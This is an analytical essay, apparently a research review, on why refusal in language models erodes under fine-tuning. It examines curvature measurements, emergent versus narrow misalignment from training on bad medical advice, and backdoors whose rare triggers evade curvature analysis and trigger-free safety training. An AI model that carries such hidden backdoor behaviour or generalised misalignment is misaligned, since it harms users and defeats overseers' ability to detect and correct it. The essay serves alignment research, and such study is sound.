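A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Suppose refusal depends only on b, with damage ½b², and the fine-tuning loss is ab − a. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so at first only a changes. But the slope of the loss in b equals a, so as a grows, training pushes b away from zero. After time t, a is about t and b is about −½t². The damage is then about ⅛t⁴, so training for twice as long causes about 16 times as much damage.

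The general proof has a gap because it drops the error in the approximation ½δᵀFδ at the last line. This error is third order in δ. Since the weights have moved a distance proportional to t, the error could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

If F has exactly zero curvature along g, the t³ term vanishes, because otherwise the KL divergence would be negative for a step in one direction along g. But the outputs can curve in a way that cancels the drift. In the two-weight model, suppose that refusal depends on b + ½a² instead of b. All three conditions still hold, with the same γ, because the extra term has no slope at the start. However, ½a² almost exactly offsets b, so the damage grows only as t⁸/128. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such cancellation.

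Springer and colleagues suggest that the law explains why refusal can seem to fail suddenly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't need curvature coupling. They show that a small change in the model's scores changes the probability of an aligned answer in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that probability given the text so far. This factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so a model that almost always refuses changes slowly at first.

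For example, suppose the score for refusing starts 7 points above the score for complying and falls by one point every ten steps. The probability of refusal is 99.9% at the start, 98% after 30 steps, 50% after 70 and 12% after 90. The scores change at a constant rate throughout, but a researcher who tracked only refusals would see the refusal rate hold nearly steady and then collapse. Distinguishing the two accounts would require measuring the KL divergence during early fine-tuning, when refusal rates have barely changed.

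### Testing the sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on two models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They used 100 safe answers to compute a separate matrix for each weight matrix, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix, as the first condition requires.

Some of this fall was unavoidable, because with one gradient per answer, 100 answers give at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Springer and colleagues show no spectrum for other kinds of text, so the steep fall might appear for any set of 100 answers. They also computed the gradients from given answers, which yields the empirical Fisher, while their theorem concerns the true Fisher.

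Next, they fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from each weight change. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that damaged refusal more, although one damaging dataset did not stand out clearly from the harmless ones. The relationship was unclear for LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

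The score grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that moves the weights further will score higher whatever the direction. Comparing each update with random updates of the same length would show how much the direction matters. The score also requires the final weight change, so it cannot be used to assess a dataset before training, but it can be used to flag a fine-tuned model before anyone tests its behaviour.

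These experiments test neither the coupling condition nor the fourth-power law, because Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or track the damage over time. Two of the harmless LoRA runs left LLaMA's harmfulness score at 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues describe degradation as unavoidable.

### Refusal curvature before and after alignment training

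In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the curvature of refusal with that of answering science questions. Their main curvature results cover three stages of a language model: a baseline that already followed instructions and usually refused harmful requests, the same model after further training on about 10,000 refusals, and that refusal-trained model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At each stage, they computed the empirical Fisher for each weight matrix on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They did the same with 100 science questions and their correct answers, replacing the refusal-trained model with one trained on such questions.

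In the baseline, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The sharpest direction in each matrix accounted for an average of 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for refusals and 0.271 for science questions. The five sharpest directions together accounted for 0.657 for refusals and 0.516 for science questions. The difference was widest near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the sharpest direction's share was 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science questions.

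The extra refusal training then lowered the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 across most of the network. After the harmless fine-tuning, curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. The largest increase, by a factor of 11.2, was in the final layer's down projection, the MLP matrix that writes to the model's main internal vector. The same matrix's curvature on science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2.

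Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. Their evidence is that the internal signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance overtook it. A few refusal examples were also enough to restore the behaviour, which suggests that much of the refusal mechanism had survived.

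Their experiment with transplanted activations is weaker evidence about where fine-tuning changed the model. They took the activation vector after the final layer of the refusal-trained model and inserted it at the same point in the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But the model computes its next-token scores from this vector using only a final normalization and the unembedding layer, so replacing it would restore almost all of the preference even if fine-tuning had changed only the early layers.

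### Flatter directions or better-learned answers

The hundredfold fall in curvature may not mean that the model became less sensitive to weight changes, because the empirical Fisher also shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the given answers. Guo and colleagues took their 100 safety prompts from the refusal-training set, so the training had taught the model to give those answers.

A simplified case with a single token and two options, refusing and complying, gives a sense of scale. If the gradient of the score stays the same, only the model's confidence matters:

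| Probability of refusing | Change in the empirical Fisher | Change in the true Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.50 to 0.95 | 100 times smaller | 5 times smaller |
| Falls from 0.95 to 0.83 | 12 times larger | 3 times larger |

A moderate gain in confidence can thus reduce the empirical Fisher a hundredfold, and a modest loss can raise it by about as much as was seen in the final layer. Real refusals contain many tokens, so this shows only that changes in confidence could be large enough to explain the measurements.

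Guo and colleagues saw curvature fall in the middle layers and rise in the last ones, which a change in confidence does not easily explain. In the single-token case, the same factor multiplies the curvature of every layer, so a loss of confidence would raise it in all of them. Fine-tuning may therefore have shifted the curvature towards the output, although a change in which tokens the model gets wrong could also affect layers differently.

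The concentration of refusal curvature could also simply reflect similar wording. Refusals often use similar phrases, while answers to science questions vary more. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher is the covariance of the gradients plus the outer product of their mean. If the gradients resemble one another, their mean is large and produces one large eigenvalue.

Modest similarity between gradients is enough to reproduce the reported shares. Suppose each set has 100 gradients of equal length, and every pair within a set has the same cosine similarity, ρ. The largest eigenvalue is then proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/100, and each of the others to (1 − ρ)/100. The largest makes up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 if ρ is about 0.37, and 0.271 if ρ is about 0.18. Refusal gradients that are about twice as similar to one another as science gradients would therefore be enough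 to explain the difference in shares, whatever part of the model produces the refusals.

Refusal could also be fragile because refusals are worded similarly, even if it has no special place in the spectrum. In the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' theory, later training undoes alignment more strongly when the model's aligned answers are less varied. The effect depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. This sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals start with ten different words equally often. Their experiments with more and less varied training data agreed with the prediction that less variety makes alignment easier to undo.

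Three changes to the measurements would help distinguish these explanations. Sampling the answers from the model would give the true Fisher matrix, which is less sensitive to confidence. Using harmful prompts from outside the training set would test whether the flattening extends beyond learned examples. Adding a control set of harmless questions with equally uniform answers would test whether the concentration is related to safety.

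### Few directions, but sharp or flat

The two studies can both find that refusal depends on few directions yet differ on sharpness, because concentration depends on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, while sharpness depends on their absolute sizes. If three eigenvalues fall from 50, 5 and 1 to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, the largest still supplies 89% of the total, but a small step along its eigenvector does a hundredth of the damage it did before.

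Springer and colleagues did not compare their models with versions without alignment training, so their experiments don't show that alignment created the sharp directions. Their theorem also holds for any positive λ, so flatter directions would reduce the predicted damage but not rule it out.

The refusal-trained models lost many of their refusals during harmless fine-tuning. They should have kept them if the flattening that Guo and colleagues measured was real and made refusal robust. Either the measured flatness mostly reflected confidence in the training answers, or it covered too small a region around the original weights to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

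Neither study shows whether refusal shares mechanisms with other behaviours. Both compute the curvature for refusal from safety data alone, so a sharp direction shows what refusals have in common. In ordinary text, the curvature along that direction also depends on how many inputs are sensitive to it. Suppose a direction has curvature 500 on harmful requests, which make up one prompt in 10,000. Its average curvature across all prompts is 0.05 if no other prompt is sensitive to it, and about 1.05 if every other prompt has curvature 1 along it. The spectrum computed from safety data is the same in both cases.

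A direct test would measure curvature along the sharpest refusal directions on each example of ordinary text. A high participation ratio would show that many ordinary outputs are also sensitive to these directions. Even then, two behaviours can share a direction in the last layers without sharing the circuits that lead to it.

### Directions that safety shares with useful abilities

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that affect safety alone, using weight changes instead of curvature. For five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they subtracted the weights before alignment from those after it and took the leading singular directions of the difference. They repeated the analysis with models trained only on safe answers.

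They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length in the leading alignment directions as in random subspaces of the same size. But keeping only the part in the alignment directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and after training on harmful answers, it increased harmful behaviour more.

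Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive in these directions, and that safety is entangled with general learning. Consistent with this, when they compared the weight changes from safety training and harmful training, at least one other pair always overlapped as much or more. Removing the alignment directions from an update that mixed useful and harmful examples also reduced both usefulness and harm, without selectively reducing harm.

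Of these results, this one comes closest to direct evidence of sharing, and it suggests that machinery relevant to safety is widely used. But Ponkshe and colleagues did not measure curvature, so the directions may not be Hessian or Fisher outliers. Their projection also selects only the directions in which a weight matrix writes its output, so it can't separate two mechanisms that read different inputs and write to the same place. Safety could therefore still have its own machinery on the input side.

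### Narrow and general misalignment

Sharing can spread harmful behaviour as well as safeguards. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one field starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. The 2025 research post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares this general outcome with a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only in the field it was trained on.

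Ordinary training on bad medical advice produced the general solution. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other subjects. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions.

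They compared the solutions in three forms: a vector added to the model's activations, and two sizes of LoRA adapter. In every form, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change in the parameters. To test stability, they replaced the trained parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε is the noise level. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

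The noise test is related to curvature but does not measure an eigenvalue. If the noise vector y has the same length as the solution x, a small noise level ε raises the loss by roughly ½ε²‖x‖² times the average curvature in the directions tested. The narrow solution may therefore be sharper, but it may also have received more noise because it is longer. With equal curvature, the loss of a solution 1.5 times as long would rise 2.25 times as much at the same noise level. Adding noise of equal absolute size to both solutions would remove this ambiguity.

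The return to the general solution is also weaker evidence about sharpness than it might seem, because the narrow solution had a higher loss on the medical data. Once the penalty was gone, training could lower the loss by moving away from it. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced a narrow one, so each solution was stable only under the objective that favoured it.

The post also reports that, on medical questions, the general solution changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one, as measured by KL divergence. If the general solution's parameter change was no larger in norm than the narrow one's, then under the quadratic approximation the original model had at least twice as much Fisher curvature along the general direction as along the narrow one. This would fit the idea that pretraining had already created a sensitive direction for general misalignment.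 But the changes may be too large for that approximation, and the researchers did not measure the Fisher matrix.

Researchers discussing the post suggest that the narrow solution fits the medical data less well because, unlike the general solution, it has to classify each question as medical or not. Any uncertainty in that classification lowers the probability it gives to the bad answer in the training data. On this view, the narrow behaviour uses the same mechanism as the general one, plus a condition that controls when it operates.

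Narrow behaviours could still lie in flat directions even though the narrow solution is less stable on its own data. The noise test used only medical questions, on which the narrow behaviour is active. The curvature of the condition that singles out medicine could be small when averaged over all the prompts a model receives.

### A harmful behaviour with a rare trigger

Some harmful behaviours may depend on a condition that ordinary inputs almost never meet. Suppose a model acts normally except on one input in a million, which contains a particular trigger. On that input, the loss has curvature 200 along the direction that detects the trigger, and no other input is sensitive to that direction. What a researcher sees depends on the data used to compute the curvature:

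| Data used | Curvature along the trigger direction |
|---|---|
| All inputs, at their natural frequency | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 inputs, none with the trigger | 0 |
| 100,000 inputs, one with the trigger | 0.002 |
| Inputs with the trigger only | 200 |

A random sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger. The trigger direction looks the same as one the model never uses if the sample lacks the trigger, and the same as one used for a single memorized sentence if the sample contains it.

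The trigger direction would need a curvature of a million on its own input to match a direction that has curvature 1 on every input. Such a high curvature is even less likely if the model is confident in the harmful output, since confidence lowers the Fisher curvature.

The rest of the harmful behaviour may well use sharp directions. For example, a model that writes flawed code in response to a trigger presumably relies on its general ability to write code. The directions used for that ability would stand out in the spectrum, but they would also do so in a model without the trigger. Ordinary data hardly reveal the part that differs between the two models.

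Computing the curvature on triggered inputs would expose that part, but collecting those inputs requires knowing the trigger. Deleting flat directions might disable the trigger by chance, along with other rarely used content, but a researcher couldn't check whether the deletion had worked without a triggered input.

Experiments with backdoors, behaviours deliberately planted behind a trigger, give mixed results about sharpness. *BackdoorBench* (2024) measured the Hessian of image classifiers separately on clean and triggered images. Most of the classifiers with backdoors were relatively flat on clean images. Results on triggered images varied, and for some types of backdoor the loss was even flatter than on clean images. Even with a known trigger, measuring the Hessian on triggered images therefore doesn't guarantee a large eigenvalue, perhaps because a network can respond to a trigger very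 reliably.

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the opposite for clean data, finding that image classifiers with backdoors were sharper than those without. It conjectures that learning two different kinds of data leads to a sharper solution. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that adding a backdoor to logistic regression only marginally increased the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but increased the curvature with respect to the input much more. Even if backdoors consistently raised the largest eigenvalue, a researcher would need a clean version of the same model for comparison, since training settings and the scale of the weights also affect that eigenvalue.

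Behavioural tests also depend on knowing the trigger. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, planted a backdoor in language models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training with the known trigger removed the backdoor quickly, but safety training without the trigger did not remove it at four of the five sizes.
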